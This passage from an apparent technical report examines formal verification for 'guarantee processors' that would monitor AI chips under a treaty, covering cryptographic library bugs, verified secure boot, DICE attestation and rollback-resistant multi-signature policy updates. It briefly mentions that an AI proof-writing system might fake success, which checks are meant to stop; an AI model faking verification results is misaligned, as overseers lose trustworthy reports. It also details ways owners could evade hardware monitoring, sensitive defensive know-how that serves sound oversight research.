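Kobeissi sorts the vulnerabilities into five types, each of which could also occur in a guarantee processor.

| Type of failure | Example from Cryspen's libraries | Possible equivalent in a guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|
| The processor does not behave as the proof's model assumes | The SHA-3 substitute on some ARM chips | Wrong hashes on a core that the library's developers never tested |
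| Code that calls a verified routine omits a check or mishandles an error | One malformed message crashes the program | The owner sends a bad packet to stop the guarantee processor |
| The specification omits something that users need | Anyone can turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid one | A system that identifies reports by their signatures counts one twice |
| Code that joins verified parts contains a mistake | The ML-DSA verifier uses the wrong limit | Two auditors disagree about whether firmware has a valid signature |
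| The specification or proof is wrong | x² in place of xy | A false statement that everyone believes a tool has checked |

The crash in the second row happened because the surrounding unverified code discarded an error that the verified AES-GCM routine had correctly reported. The correct error handling was just below, commented out. In a guarantee processor, a crash like this would let the owner stop the monitoring at will, so the AI chip would have to stop whenever the monitoring did.

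The ML-DSA mistake affects firmware checks. At the algorithm's middle security level, every number in one part of a signature must have an absolute value below 524,092. libcrux set the limit at 1,048,380 instead. The signature format cannot represent anything above 524,288, so the check never rejected a signature. This hardly helps a forger without the private key, because the format's limit is only 0.04% above the correct one. But someone who holds the key could sign firmware that libcrux accepts and other verifiers reject. If the mistake were in a guarantee processor's read-only boot program, it would be permanent, and rival governments might disagree about which firmware was valid.

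Kobeissi found the same five types in Amazon's verified cryptography, but Amazon manages them differently. It says openly that only parts of the library have proofs, runs the proofs automatically after every change, and keeps a machine-readable record of what it has verified for each platform. *Verified cryptographic code for everybody*, an earlier paper on Amazon's library, also states openly that its proofs cover only certain input lengths, chosen to exercise every branch in the code.

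### Cryspen's reply

Bhargavan conceded in February 2026 that a proof about source code does not carry over unconditionally to the finished program, and called libcrux a young library still in pre-release. Bhargavan also said that over nine years, the HACL* team twice found errors in the specifications it was verifying against, and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the roughly 1,800 lines of handwritten C that support the generated code.

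Kobeissi published the three ML-KEM errors in response to Bhargavan's claim that every bug so far had been in unverified code. That claim is defensible if it refers only to code that runs, since that code was correct despite all four specification and proof errors. Bhargavan's other claim, that Cryspen reran the proofs before accepting any change, is harder to defend, at least for the modules that the build accepted without checking.

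The two sides also disagreed over disclosure. Symbolic Software (2026) says that it proposed four fixes, and that Cryspen closed them, blocked its account and then applied the fixes without credit. The hpke-rs maintainers' GitHub advisory does credit Kobeissi with reporting the counter overflow. Cryspen began rewriting its documentation and its policy on security advisories in February, and corrected the ML-DSA verifier in March.

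More bugs have since been found. In May, RustSec's *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case* (2026) reported that the ML-DSA verifier could accept an invalid signature under a maliciously generated public key. This bug affected only the AVX2 version. The portable version of SHAKE, a hash function with adjustable output length, could also drop bytes when a program requested the output in several pieces. RustSec (2026) notes that libcrux's own ML-KEM and ML-DSA do not trigger the SHAKE bug. Cryspen's developers have fixed both bugs.

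### When the model differs from the program

In April 2026, Kobeissi examined hax, the tool that translates Cryspen's Rust code into F*. The translation has 35 stages, and no one has proved that they preserve the program's meaning. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) presents five small programs that pass ordinary tests and that hax translates without a warning, but whose proofs miss something important. The programs are demonstrations and do not show bugs in libcrux.

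One demonstration concerns ML-DSA signing. The signer computes z = y + c·s₁, where s₁ is part of the private key, c comes from the message and y is a random mask. If any number in z is too large, z could reveal something about s₁, so the signer discards it and tries again. Without this step, an attacker could recover the key from about 1,000 signatures. To prove what such a loop does, F* needs a quantity that falls on every pass. If the programmer does not supply one, hax inserts a constant zero, which never falls. F* can then prove nothing about what the loop does, so it can't distinguish the correct version from one with the size check reversed. Ordinary tests would catch the reversed version, because a correct verifier rejects some of its signatures.

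hax's model also handles integer overflow differently from the compiled code. In the model, a sum that is too large stops the program, but in a release build of the Rust code it silently wraps around by default. The proof holds as long as every caller keeps the inputs within the stated range, but unverified callers may not. Developers of a guarantee processor could remove this difference by setting the compiler to keep Rust's overflow checks in release builds.

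The model leaves some operations undefined. It specifies in F* that rotating the bits of a 32-bit number gives another 32-bit number, but not which one. A proof therefore cannot distinguish ChaCha20, a common cipher, from a weaker cipher with every rotation off by one bit. Testing against published values would expose that mistake immediately.

The demonstration most relevant to a guarantee processor uses an instruction that makes F* accept a statement without proof. Kobeissi wrote code that sets a bit in a private key where it should clear it, then added an assumption that the bit is clear. The contradiction lets F* prove anything about the rest of the function, and every check passes. A state that helped design the device could hide a planted weakness behind a similar false assumption. An auditor can find these instructions with a text search, but has to judge each assumption by hand.

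Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* acknowledges that hax provides real verification for loops with fixed limits and arithmetic with stated bounds, where F* rejects code that breaks its contract. The loop problem needs a one-line fix, and HACL* already defines rotations correctly. But hax also ignores the clean-up code that Rust runs when a program finishes with a piece of data, and fixing that would require a different method of translation. Programmers often use this code to erase keys from memory, so a proof through hax can't show that a guarantee processor has erased a key.

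### Questions for an auditor

Kobeissi's paper describes an audit that needs only a text editor and standard command-line tools. Four questions matter most for a guarantee processor.

1. Which code paths have proofs? The auditor should search the source for annotations that exclude code, and the build scripts for modules that the proof tool accepts unchecked. In February 2026, libcrux's list for ML-DSA had 27 modules to verify, including arithmetic and encoding. The top-level code for signing and verifying was on the unchecked list.

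2. Do the proofs run on every build? An auditor should rerun them all with every exemption switched off, and then put a deliberate mistake into the code to see whether the build fails. AI makes such reruns more important, because it can produce proofs faster than people can read them. CryptoProver, the system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), wrote the internal specifications and proofs for production code in 11.4 hours, at a cost of $467. Its designers rely on mechanical checks, where possible, to stop the AI from faking success.

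3. Who reviewed the specification? People still wrote the top-level contracts for CryptoProver, and a mistake there would pass every check. Reviewers should compare each constant and step with the published standard, and run the specification on known examples. Decompressing a single zero would have exposed the wrong constant in ML-KEM. For a treaty, two rival governments could each write a specification independently and have a proof tool check that the two agree.

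4. Does the deployed processor run the code that has the proof? CryptoProver's proofs cover portable code but not the vector versions, which would suit a guarantee processor with a simple core. But no proof about software covers a dedicated AES circuit.

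## What has been proved about secure boot and measured boot?

Boot code calls the cryptographic library, acts on the result and hands control to the next program. Many of Cryspen's bugs were in code like this. Several groups have proved that boot code works as intended, but mostly for programs they wrote themselves. In November 2026, AI agents were still finding bugs in the firmware of real security chips.

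### How OpenTitan starts

OpenTitan is an open-source design for a root of trust, the small chip that the rest of a computer relies on to start safely. Its first chip, Earl Grey, ships in Chromebooks, according to *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) by lowRISC, the non-profit company that hosts the project. OpenTitan is a natural starting point for a guarantee processor because anyone can inspect its hardware design and firmware.

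Two parties sign the chip's firmware. The Silicon Creator sets up the chip at the factory, and this role can never pass to another party. The Silicon Owner signs everything after the second boot stage and can transfer its role. In a guarantee processor, the data centre that bought the chip could not be the Silicon Owner, because it could then sign firmware that did not follow the rules.

OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes the chain:

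1. At power-on, the hardware lets the processor execute only the code in ROM, which nobody can change after manufacture. The ROM code can read the rest of memory, but nothing there can run yet.
2. The ROM code finds the second stage, ROM_EXT, and reads its manifest, a header with the signatures, the public keys and the start and end of the code. An attacker could sign an image with a new key and put that key in the manifest. The ROM code therefore uses the manifest only to choose among public keys that the factory stored in the chip, and stops if none matches.
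3. It computes a SHA-256 hash of the image. The hash also covers details such as the device's identity and whether it is a test or production chip. The ROM code reads these from the hardware, not from the manifest. If the signer approved an image only for test chips, the hash comes out differently on a production chip and the signature fails.
4. It checks the signatures against the hash and the stored keys. If they fail, it tries a second copy of ROM_EXT, and if that fails too, the chip does not boot.
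5. It sets the memory protection unit, a circuit that controls which regions of memory the processor may read, write or execute, so that ROM_EXT can run. Then it jumps there.
6. ROM_EXT repeats the process for the Silicon Owner's first program. Before handing over, it makes the Silicon Creator's regions of memory unwritable.

The stored keys are public, so the chip doesn't need to keep them secret, but it must prevent an attacker from changing them. Earl Grey keeps them in one-time-programmable memory, whose bits can change in only one direction. The factory locks this memory and stores a hash of all the keys with it. The ROM code must verify the hash before it uses any key, as OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains.

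Earl Grey can store four keys for ECDSA-P256, a conventional elliptic-curve signature, and four for SLH-DSA, the hash-based scheme. The manufacturer decides whether firmware also needs an SLH-DSA signature, according to *Future of PQC on OpenTitan*, a post by people who worked on that code.

The next generation, Earl Grey 2, moves to ML-DSA, and its designers expect to work on the chip into the first half of 2027. A device on a PCIe connection, the usual link between a server and its accelerators, has to finish secure boot within 120 milliseconds of power-on. lowRISC reports that one ML-DSA check takes about 300,000 clock cycles on the new hardware, or 3 milliseconds at 100 MHz. The documented scheme pairs ML-DSA with ECDSA, not with SLH-DSA, so its resistance to quantum attack would depend only on the hardness of lattice problems.

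OpenTitan's *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* proposes a second ROM partition that a manufacturer could correct by burning fuses, in the factory or later. This would help with a bug like the wrong limit in libcrux's ML-DSA verifier. In a guarantee processor, it would also create another way to change the code that everything else depends on, so the treaty parties would need to control who can burn the fuses.

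### Eleven properties and six attacks

In 2021, two groups of students at Aalborg University tried to verify OpenTitan's first boot stage. The real code was unfinished, so they wrote their own C version from the documentation. Their results apply to that program and an early design with RSA signatures, not to the chips now shipping.

*Formally Verifying the Correctness and Safety of OpenTitan Boot Code using CBMC* (Søndergaard and Jensen, 2021) uses the bounded model checker CBMC, which translates a C program and a stated property into a logical formula. The formula has a solution exactly when some run of the program violates the property. A solver then searches for a solution, which would give the programmer a concrete example of the failure. If there is none, the property holds on every run within the limits of the model. The main limit is that CBMC unrolls loops a fixed number of times,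 though it can check that this number was large enough.

Checking RSA or SHA-256 in full this way is infeasible, so the students replaced the RSA circuit with a function that returns an arbitrary 256-bit string, and for most checks did the same with the hash. CBMC covers every string these functions might return. It therefore checks that the boot code correctly handles any output from the hardware, but not that the output itself is correct.

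They checked eleven properties, numbered 0 to 10:

- Property 0 is that the code has no bugs of the kinds that CBMC looks for automatically, such as reading outside an array.
- Properties 1 to 5 cover the checks on an image. It must carry a signature and use a trusted key, the hash must have the right form and cover the right data, and the signature must pass.
- Properties 6 to 8 cover what happens next. A valid image runs, an invalid one makes the boot code try the next image, and a failure routine takes over if no image is valid.
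- Properties 9 and 10 cover memory. Flash memory starts out read-only, and only a valid image becomes executable.

All eleven properties held, and checking them took less than an hour on a laptop. For property 0, CBMC generated 655 checks, and the only one that failed concerned memory that the students had allocated for the model itself.

The proof assumed that images were at most 10 bytes long, because longer ones would have taken too much computation. Some of the tests were also nearly copies of the code under test. Søndergaard and Jensen point out that in one case they checked a function against more or less the same function, which would hide any mistake common to both.

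The proof also assumed that nobody attacks the hardware. The students then dropped that assumption and considered six physical attacks.

| Attack | Result |
|---|---|
| The hash circuit returns whatever value the signature requires | No property fails, although a forged image would boot |
| The circuit that checks signatures gives wrong answers | Property 5 fails: an image with an invalid signature can boot |
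| An attacker adds a key to the trusted list | Properties 2 and 5 fail: an untrusted key passes |
| An attacker replaces the failure routines | Properties 6 and 8 fail: malicious code runs when booting fails |
| The memory protection unit malfunctions | Not modelled, because the modelled code would behave the same |
| The manifest gives the wrong length for the image | Too long causes memory errors; too short breaks no property, but leaves the end of the image unchecked |

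The attack on the hash circuit would matter most for a guarantee processor, because the attacker could boot any firmware and CBMC would still report that all eleven properties hold. The length attack is less serious than it looks, because the length is part of the signed data and changing it after signing should invalidate the signature. An attacker would need an image that somebody had signed with the wrong length.

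In that early design, a boot policy in flash memory held the addresses of the failure routines, and the boot code never checked whether anyone had altered the policy. Signing the images didn't prevent the attack, because the device would still jump to unsigned code when an image failed verification.

The other group, Møller, Pedersen and Bøgedal, modelled the hardware and firmware together in Uppaal, a tool that represents a system as a set of interacting state machines and explores the states they can reach. In *Formally Verifying Security Properties for OpenTitan Boot Code with Uppaal* (2021), they fully verified five of eight security goals and partly verified two. The eighth failed partly because the documentation was too vague. They also deliberately introduced errors into the hashing, the signature check and the calculation of key identifiers to see whether the verification would expose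 them.

Looking at the hardware paid off. OpenTitan's HMAC circuit, which computes message authentication codes, had a command to wipe its secret key. Møller, Søndergaard and others from both groups presented the circuit's code in *Preliminary Security Analysis, Formalisation, and Verification of OpenTitan Secure Boot Code* (2021). The command did not overwrite the 256-bit key k. It combined the key with a 32-bit value w, repeated eight times, by exclusive-or:

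k′ = k ⊕ (w, w, w, w, w, w, w, w)

If w is zero, the key does not change, and wiping twice with the same w restores the original key. Even if w is random and used only once, an attacker who reads k′ has only 2^32 possible keys to try. Firmware could therefore be proved to call the wipe command at the right moment while the secret remained recoverable.

### Since 2021

Later work has examined some of the hardware that the students assumed would work. Researchers traced how information flows through OpenTitan's one-time-programmable memory, which now stores the boot keys. They found and fixed a potential weakness, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification*. *SYNFI* (2022) presents a tool for testing, before manufacture, whether the chip's defences against deliberately induced faults work. This addresses another assumption behind the boot proofs, that nobody can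 induce a fault to get the processor past a signature check.

The proofs also assume that the processor executes its instructions correctly. Design and Reuse's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* reports that a team at Oxford has formally verified CHERIoT-Ibex, a version of OpenTitan's processor core with hardware protection against memory errors. Earl Grey 2 will offer a similar configuration.

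nmoroze's *Kronos*, a master's thesis project, is about restarting. It includes a chip based on part of OpenTitan and boot code that clears the chip's internal state, with a proof that secrets from before a reset can't influence its outputs afterwards. A guarantee processor would benefit from this if several customers used the same AI chip in turn. The proof covers the digital design, so it assumes that the manufactured circuit matches.

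Proofs about production boot code tend to be narrower. Cook and others used CBMC to verify the memory safety of the code that boots machines in Amazon's data centres, according to the survey of earlier work in *PA-Boot* (2022), a preprint on secure boot. A proof of memory safety does not show that the code checks the right signature.

Recent bugs in Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that chip designers build into data-centre processors, illustrate the difference. Its firmware is in Rust, a largely memory-safe language, but *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) counts 34 security-relevant bugs that developers fixed in its core firmware between April and October 2026. Fifteen were failures such as missing authorisation or improper signature checks. In one Caliptra bug, the firmware accepted certain commands without checking the caller's privileges, which could let an unprivileged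 program read or write memory directly. To rule this out with a proof, somebody would first have to specify who may issue each of more than 100 commands.

MacDonald and colleagues also used AI agents to search for new bugs. The projects' maintainers confirmed three in OpenTitan's ROM_EXT, five in the top level of Earl Grey's circuit design, and nine in a Caliptra companion controller's boot ROM and communication protocols. Some are missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only in combination with something else, such as a physical attack. But the agents found bugs in ROM_EXT even though the files they examined have only about 1,300 lines of code and OpenTitan's developers had designed it for security from the start. The case for proving more about boot code is therefore stronger than it was in 2021. Bugs in the circuit design can't be fixed once a chip is made, so a designer of guarantee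 processors should also run searches like this before manufacture.

### Keys that depend on the firmware

Traditional measured boot records the firmware hashes in a separate security chip, the Trusted Platform Module. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) is a cheaper industry standard that needs very little special hardware and uses the hashes to derive secret keys.

Each device has a random *unique device secret*, or UDS. At power-on, code that nobody can modify hashes the first layer of changeable firmware, L₀, and combines the hash with the UDS. L₀ then does the same for the next layer, L₁. The results are called compound device identifiers, or CDIs:

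CDI₀ = HMAC(UDS, Hash(L₀))

CDI₁ = HMAC(CDI₀, Hash(L₁))

HMAC is a message authentication code built from a hash function. Its output looks random to anyone without the key, which here is the previous layer's secret. If an attacker changes L₀, both CDI₀ and CDI₁ change. If the attacker changes only L₁, only CDI₁ changes. The altered L₁ can't calculate the secret that the genuine L₁ would have received, because it has access to neither CDI₀ nor the UDS.

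This works only if later layers cannot read the earlier secrets. Before L₀ starts, the boot code closes a hardware latch that hides the UDS until the next reset, as *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes. L₀ must likewise erase CDI₀ before it starts L₁. OpenTitan goes further by keeping its root keys in a hardware key manager, where no software can read them.

For attestation, L₀ derives two key pairs. One depends only on CDI₀ and identifies the device as long as L₀ stays the same. The other also depends on L₁, which can use it as an attestation key. L₀ uses the first key to sign a certificate for the second. When the owner installs a different L₁, the device gets a new attestation key and certificate, and the verifier can see that the firmware has changed.

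Like any form of measured boot, DICE lets bad firmware run, though with different keys. *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* (2022) describes another limit, which is that DICE measures firmware only when it loads. If an attacker later uses a bug to compromise the running firmware, the hash still matches the one the verifier expects, and the attacker can use the genuine attestation key. One remedy in the paper is to add secure boot and a way to force a reset, so that an infection lasts only until the next restart. But the attacker could exploit the same bug again until someone fixes it.

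### DICE*

A bug is especially bad in the first two pieces of DICE code, which are the ROM code that reads the UDS and L₀. Nobody can fix the ROM code, and a fix to L₀ changes the device's long-term identity key and certificate. A leaked UDS would let an attacker impersonate the device with any firmware. In *DICE⋆*, Tao, Rastogi and colleagues therefore wrote verified versions of both pieces in F*, using cryptography from HACL*.

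The ROM part's contract is close to a summary of the standard. Under it, the code reports success if and only if L₀ has passed a signature check and the output equals HMAC(UDS, Hash(L₀)). Before returning, the code closes the latch and erases the stack, the working memory that might still hold copies of the UDS, and it leaves all other memory unchanged. Because it includes the signature check, this code performs both secure boot and measured boot.

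L₀ has to create certificates in X.509, the format that websites also use. Tao and colleagues proved that two different certificates can never be encoded as the same string of bytes:

encode(m₁) = encode(m₂) implies m₁ = m₂

Without this, one signature might be valid for two different statements. The encoder is hard to write because each field begins with its own length, and that length takes up a varying number of bytes. The encoder therefore writes certificates backwards, so that it already knows a field's length when it has to write it.

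The proofs for both parts show that the code is functionally correct and memory-safe, is free of some kinds of timing leak, and does not reveal secrets through its outputs or leftover memory. The source is about 25,000 lines of F*, from which about 5,000 lines of C are generated. On a small ARM microcontroller, the verified code was faster than an unverified version.

| | Unverified DICE | DICE* |
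|---|---|---|
| ROM code, boot time | 786 ms | 689 ms |
| ROM code, size | 72 KB | 68 KB |
| L₀, boot time | 313 ms | 208 ms |
| L₀, size | 92 KB | 92 KB |

DICE* relies on three hardware-specific functions, which read the UDS, close the latch and erase the stack. The proof shows that the code calls them in the right order, but assumes that they work. If closing the latch left the UDS readable, or if the erase function behaved like OpenTitan's old wipe command, the secret could leak even though every theorem held. Anyone building a guarantee processor would have to verify these functions for their particular chip.

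The total of about 0.9 seconds is also far above the 120 milliseconds that PCIe allows. Dedicated circuits for hashing and signatures would probably solve this, but the proof does not cover them. The designer would also have to replace HACL*'s signatures with a quantum-resistant scheme and redo the parts of the proof that depend on them.

### When somebody swaps the processor

Even perfect boot code depends on running on the right chip. Large servers often have several processors, and normally only one of them checks the firmware. Once the operating system is ready, that processor starts the others and gives them full access without checking what they are.

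Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PA-Boot*, consider an attacker who intercepts a server on its way to the customer. The attacker could replace one of the secondary processors with a malicious one, which could then read secrets from shared memory or overwrite the operating system as it loads. The attacker could also solder an extra chip onto the wires between the processors and change the wake-up message, so that a secondary processor runs the attacker's code.

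PA-Boot adds two steps to secure boot. The processors first exchange certificates from the server's manufacturer and check them against a hash in their boot ROM. The main processor then sends the other a challenge that it can answer only with the private key inside the genuine chip. From then on, the processors encrypt their messages to each other. A substitute processor fails the challenge, and an added chip can't read or usefully alter the messages. In either case, the server stops booting.

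The proof is in Isabelle, the tool that Apple used for corecrypto. Its 348 lemmas and theorems, in about 7,100 lines, cover the protocol's correctness and its ability to detect these attacks. The proof applies to a detailed model of PA-Boot, not directly to the C implementation. Zhang and colleagues checked the C code against the model by reviewing it and by comparing its behaviour with that of a program generated from the model. This is good evidence that the code and model match, but a reviewer could still miss a difference. On a simulated ARM system, PA-Boot added 4.98% to the time needed to boot Linux.

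A similar protocol would suit a guarantee processor, which should verify that it is connected to the AI chip it was built to monitor. Otherwise, the owner could have it monitor an idle chip while training on another. The AI chip should also check the guarantee processor, and should not run without it.

The hardware assumptions would be harder to justify, though. PA-Boot trusts the main processor and the cryptographic circuits, treats the boot ROM as unchangeable and leaves side channels out of scope. It also assumes that nobody can copy the private key out of a genuine chip. Zhang and colleagues accept that an attacker with a scanning electron microscope might do this in theory, but call it impractical because of the knowledge, time and equipment required. That judgement is reasonable for an attacker who intercepts a delivery, but a state that owns thousands of the devices might have all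 three.

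## How can a chip accept authorised policy updates and refuse old ones?

The rules in a guarantee processor will have to change. A limit of 10^26 FLOP may turn out to be too loose, and developers will find bugs in the firmware that enforces it. Some owners will prefer the old limit or the buggy firmware, and every update reaches the device through its owner. The device therefore has to accept updates that the right parties have approved and reject those they have since replaced.

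### Three signatures out of five

Petrie and Aarne give a short piece of pseudocode for approving updates. Its inputs are the new firmware, a list of signatures with the signers' names, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and a number k. Suppose that five governments, A to E, hold signing keys and that k is 3. The device then does the following:

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the firmware.
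2. It takes the first signature and looks up the signer. If the signer is not in the table, it moves on to the next signature.
3. It also moves on if it has already counted a valid signature from that signer.
4. Otherwise, it checks the signature against the hash. If the signature passes, the device adds the signer to its count.
5. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches three, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

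Without step 3, government A could approve an update alone by attaching its signature three times.

Under this rule, any three governments can pass an update over the objections of the other two. When k of n signers must approve an update, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, which is three here. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. They doubt that a major state would accept a system in which others could outvote it, for example to throttle a type of chip that it relies on. Their basic design therefore requires every approver to sign, and smaller states could act together as one approver. The drawback is that a new restriction can't take effect until the approver least worried about AI signs it.

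The threshold can also depend on the update. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing the whole system, and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within an agreed range.

### What the signatures have to cover

Suppose version 6 of the firmware allows training runs of up to 10^27 FLOP, and version 7 lowers the limit to 10^26. An owner who has kept version 6 can resubmit it, and the pseudocode will accept it because it checks only who signed the hash.

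The full flexHEG design does not have this vulnerability, since Petrie and Aarne list rollback protection among the features a guarantee processor needs. The Open Compute Project, an industry group, also requires it in *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification for data-centre equipment. But a team that verified only the pseudocode would have a sound proof for a device that is still open to rollback.

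To close the hole, the governments should sign a longer message:

m = (H(F), v, d, e)

Here H(F) is the hash of the firmware, v is its version, d is the class of device it is for, and e is the signer-set number, which goes up whenever the list of signers or the threshold changes. The device stores its own class D, the current signer-set number E, and a monotonic counter c. It installs the firmware only if at least k different members of signer set E have signed m, the hash matches, d = D, e = E and v > c. It then raises c to v before the new firmware runs. If it raised c later, the owner could obtain an attestation from version 7, cut the power before c changed, and go back to version 6.

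The device class matters because different chips may have different rules. Aarne and Petrie consider lighter rules for chips that only run finished models, and an owner should not be able to install those rules on a chip used for training.

The signer-set number prevents a device from accepting an abandoned draft after the signers change. Suppose A and B sign a draft of version 9, but no government provides the required third signature. Later, version 8 replaces the five signers with A, B and F, any two of whom can approve an update. The abandoned draft now has enough valid signatures, and its version number is above the device's counter. The device rejects it only because the draft contains the old signer-set number.

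A proof about this check should establish two things for each device. First, the device starts firmware only if enough of the signers in force at installation had approved exactly that firmware, version and device class. Second, once it has started one version, it never starts a lower one. In symbols:

Start(F, v) at time t ⇒ at least k members of set E signed (H(F), v, D, E) before t

Start(F, v) at t₁ and Start(F′, v′) at t₂, with t₁ < t₂ ⇒ v ≤ v′

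In the first line, E and k are the values at the time of installation.

### Two formal analyses

*Protocols for a two-tiered trusted computing base* (Moreira-Sanchez, Ryan and Garcia, 2022) proved very similar properties for a small security processor in devices such as routers. In its protocol, the vendor signs a package that contains the version number, the encrypted code and the public key for checking the next update. The device checks the signature and the version, decrypts the code, and writes it to whichever of two memory slots is not in use. It then checks what it has written, raises the version counter and restarts. If the power fails partway through, the device still has the old version.

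ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks in a symbolic model, proved that the processor runs only firmware that the vendor created and that the firmware version never decreases. The model assumes that the vendor's signing keys don't leak and that the processor is intact. It also has only one vendor, so it doesn't cover counting signatures or changing the threshold. An analysis of a guarantee processor would have to add both.

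Larger update systems are harder to analyse. Uptane, which updates the software in cars, builds on The Update Framework, a general design for distributing software securely. Each car gets instructions from one server and software from another, and its computers check version numbers and expiry dates before installing anything. An earlier analysis with the proof tool Tamarin used servers with 400 GB of memory, and some proofs took more than 20 hours or never finished.

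*A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework* (Lorch, Larraz and colleagues, 2024) divides the analysis between two tools. Tamarin determined which messages an attacker could forge or replay, and Kind 2 handled the version numbers, dates and sequence of steps. The study checked eight security properties in each of nine scenarios, which ranged from no attacker to one with stolen signing keys, and got an answer in 69 of the 72 cases. It found all five known attacks and six new weaknesses, which Uptane's standards body confirmed.

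One of the new attacks is a rollback. Uptane recommends but does not require that a server raise the version number whenever it changes its instructions, and that the instructions include the version of each piece of software. If a carmaker omits both, an attacker who controls the network can replay old instructions and get the car to install old software, without stealing any keys. The replay passes the car's check that version numbers never fall, because the old and new instructions have the same number. The second property above has the same gap, since v ≤ v′ allows two different programs to share a version.

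Requiring v > c at installation closes this gap, but it also prevents a device from reinstalling its current version. Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues describe a device that detects corrupted software, restarts in a safe mode and waits for a strictly newer release. If no newer release exists, it waits indefinitely. They suggest that the device could accept the same version again. A guarantee processor could do this safely if it also stored the hash of the firmware it had installed, and accepted an equal version number only when the hash matched.

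### Where to keep the counter

The proofs assume that the counter cannot fall. Such a counter can be made from fuses, which are bits that a chip can burn from 0 to 1 but never change back. The version is the number of burnt fuses, not a binary number stored in them, because going from 3 (011) to 4 (100) in binary would mean turning two ones back into zeros. In the design by Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues, the device runs the code in slot A if the count is even and slot B if it is odd, so burning one fuse selects the new version and rules out the old one in a single step.

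Each update uses up a fuse. This is fine for a treaty that revises its rules every quarter, but not for changing policies "every 10 minutes maybe", which Dalrymple wants to be possible so that governments could respond to an AI emergency.

| | Every quarter | Every ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per year | 4 | 52,560 |
| Fuses needed for ten years | 40 | 525,600 |
| Time until 64 fuses run out | 16 years | 10 hours 40 minutes |

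The alternative is rewritable memory, but the owner must not be able to restore its old contents. Encryption and authentication don't prevent this if the memory is on a separate chip. The owner can copy its contents, let the device install an update, and then put the copy back, and the old data will still carry a valid authentication tag. Moreira-Sanchez and colleagues keep the firmware on a separate chip because manufacturers often can't build rewritable memory into an advanced processor. They therefore burn a fuse whenever the chip's contents change, which is practical only because a router's security processor rarely changes them.

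A guarantee processor could keep a small rewritable memory inside the secure enclosure, so that an owner would have to break in to restore an old copy. But flash memory cells typically wear out after 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites. At one rewrite every ten minutes, even a cell that survived 100,000 would last only about two years, so the device would have to spread the writes over many cells.

Keeping two numbers makes sense. A *security version*, stored in fuses, would go up only when older firmware has a flaw so serious that it must never run again. A *policy number*, stored in rewritable memory, would go up with every change to the rules. Lowering a FLOP limit would raise only the policy number, while fixing a bug that let owners switch off the monitoring would raise both. The signatures must cover both numbers. An owner who restored old memory contents might recover last month's policy, but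 could not bring back the firmware with the bug.

The Open Compute Project specification also recommends putting security versions in signed data. In its example, the number can rise by only one step at a time, so one mistaken signature can't burn all the fuses at once. The specification requires separate storage for cancelling old signing keys, and forbids a device from cancelling its last valid key. It also warns that the backup copy of the firmware needs updating, because otherwise the device may reject the backup when it needs it.

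### Licences and clocks

A counter stops the owner from returning to an earlier version, but it doesn't make them install newer ones. A device that never receives version 8 can run version 7 for years without violating either property. This is acceptable if the guarantee processor only reports, since its attestation shows which version it is running. If the rules are meant to bind the owner, Petrie and Aarne propose that each expiring licence also state a minimum version. The guarantee processor would then stop the AI chip if its own version was below the minimum or the licence had expired.

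Licences can travel by any route, because the device checks their signatures and doesn't need to trust whoever delivers them. The IETF's *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (2026), a draft internet standard for updating small devices, likewise lets developers store signed updates on untrusted servers. Data centres cut off from the internet for security could receive licences through a data diode, a link that physically lets data in but not out.

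How quickly a new rule takes effect depends on how long licences last. An owner who renews a three-month licence on 1 January can ignore a rule issued on 2 January until the end of March. Shorter licences reduce this delay, but a lost connection then stops honest owners' work sooner. With ten-minute licences, a brief fault in the delivery system could halt every training run in a data centre.

The device also needs a way to track time. Petrie and Aarne consider a secure clock or a counter of the chip's operating cycles. A cycle counter does not need a battery, but it measures use rather than time. An owner could leave chips idle and use the leftover allowance after the rules had changed. Regular usage reports might reveal this.

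Getting the time from outside is also risky, as Lorch and colleagues found with Uptane. Instructions in Uptane have expiry dates, and the car's computers rely on messages from a time server to check them. An attacker who blocks those messages can stop the car's clock without stealing any keys, and the car then keeps accepting old instructions because they never expire. The standard did not require the car to abandon the update when the time was missing, and the accompanying advice was inconsistent, recommending in one place that the car continue and in another that it stop. A guarantee processor has to treat a missing or invalid time as an expired licence.

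Power cuts cause a similar problem. If the clock restarts at the date of the last licence, an owner could use one licence indefinitely by switching the device off shortly before the licence expires. After its clock resets, the device should therefore send out a nonce and wait for a new licence that includes it. But a device behind a data diode can't send anything, so its clock would need a battery that outlasts every power cut.

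Aarne and Petrie describe a variant in which each update expires after a set period, perhaps one month at first and three months once the firmware is stable, and the device then locks. Any approver could eventually shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next update. An approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could do this to disable its rivals' chips.

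Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current version, but this creates another way to cheat. Suppose all five governments sign a stricter update, but three of them also secretly sign an extension of the old version and use it in their own data centres. The chips there cannot detect that the stricter update exists. Aarne and Petrie's most interesting remedy is to keep each government's signing key inside a guarantee processor, which would number everything it signs and refuse to sign two conflicting documents. They leave the details to further research.

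### Changing the signers

The set of authorised signers may need to change when a treaty gains members or a government replaces a key. Dalrymple wants the update mechanism to have "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one country or a small group could start the system and others could join later without new hardware. The current signers would approve a new list of signers and a new threshold, and the device would raise its signer-set number.

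Changing the list of governments that can sign updates needs a higher threshold than an ordinary policy change. If three of five governments could change the list, they could remove the other two. The same higher threshold must apply to any update that replaces the code that counts signatures. Otherwise, three governments could pass a routine firmware update whose new code ignores the stricter rule. Changing a limit in a data file is safer, as long as the code that reads the file restricts what the file can alter.

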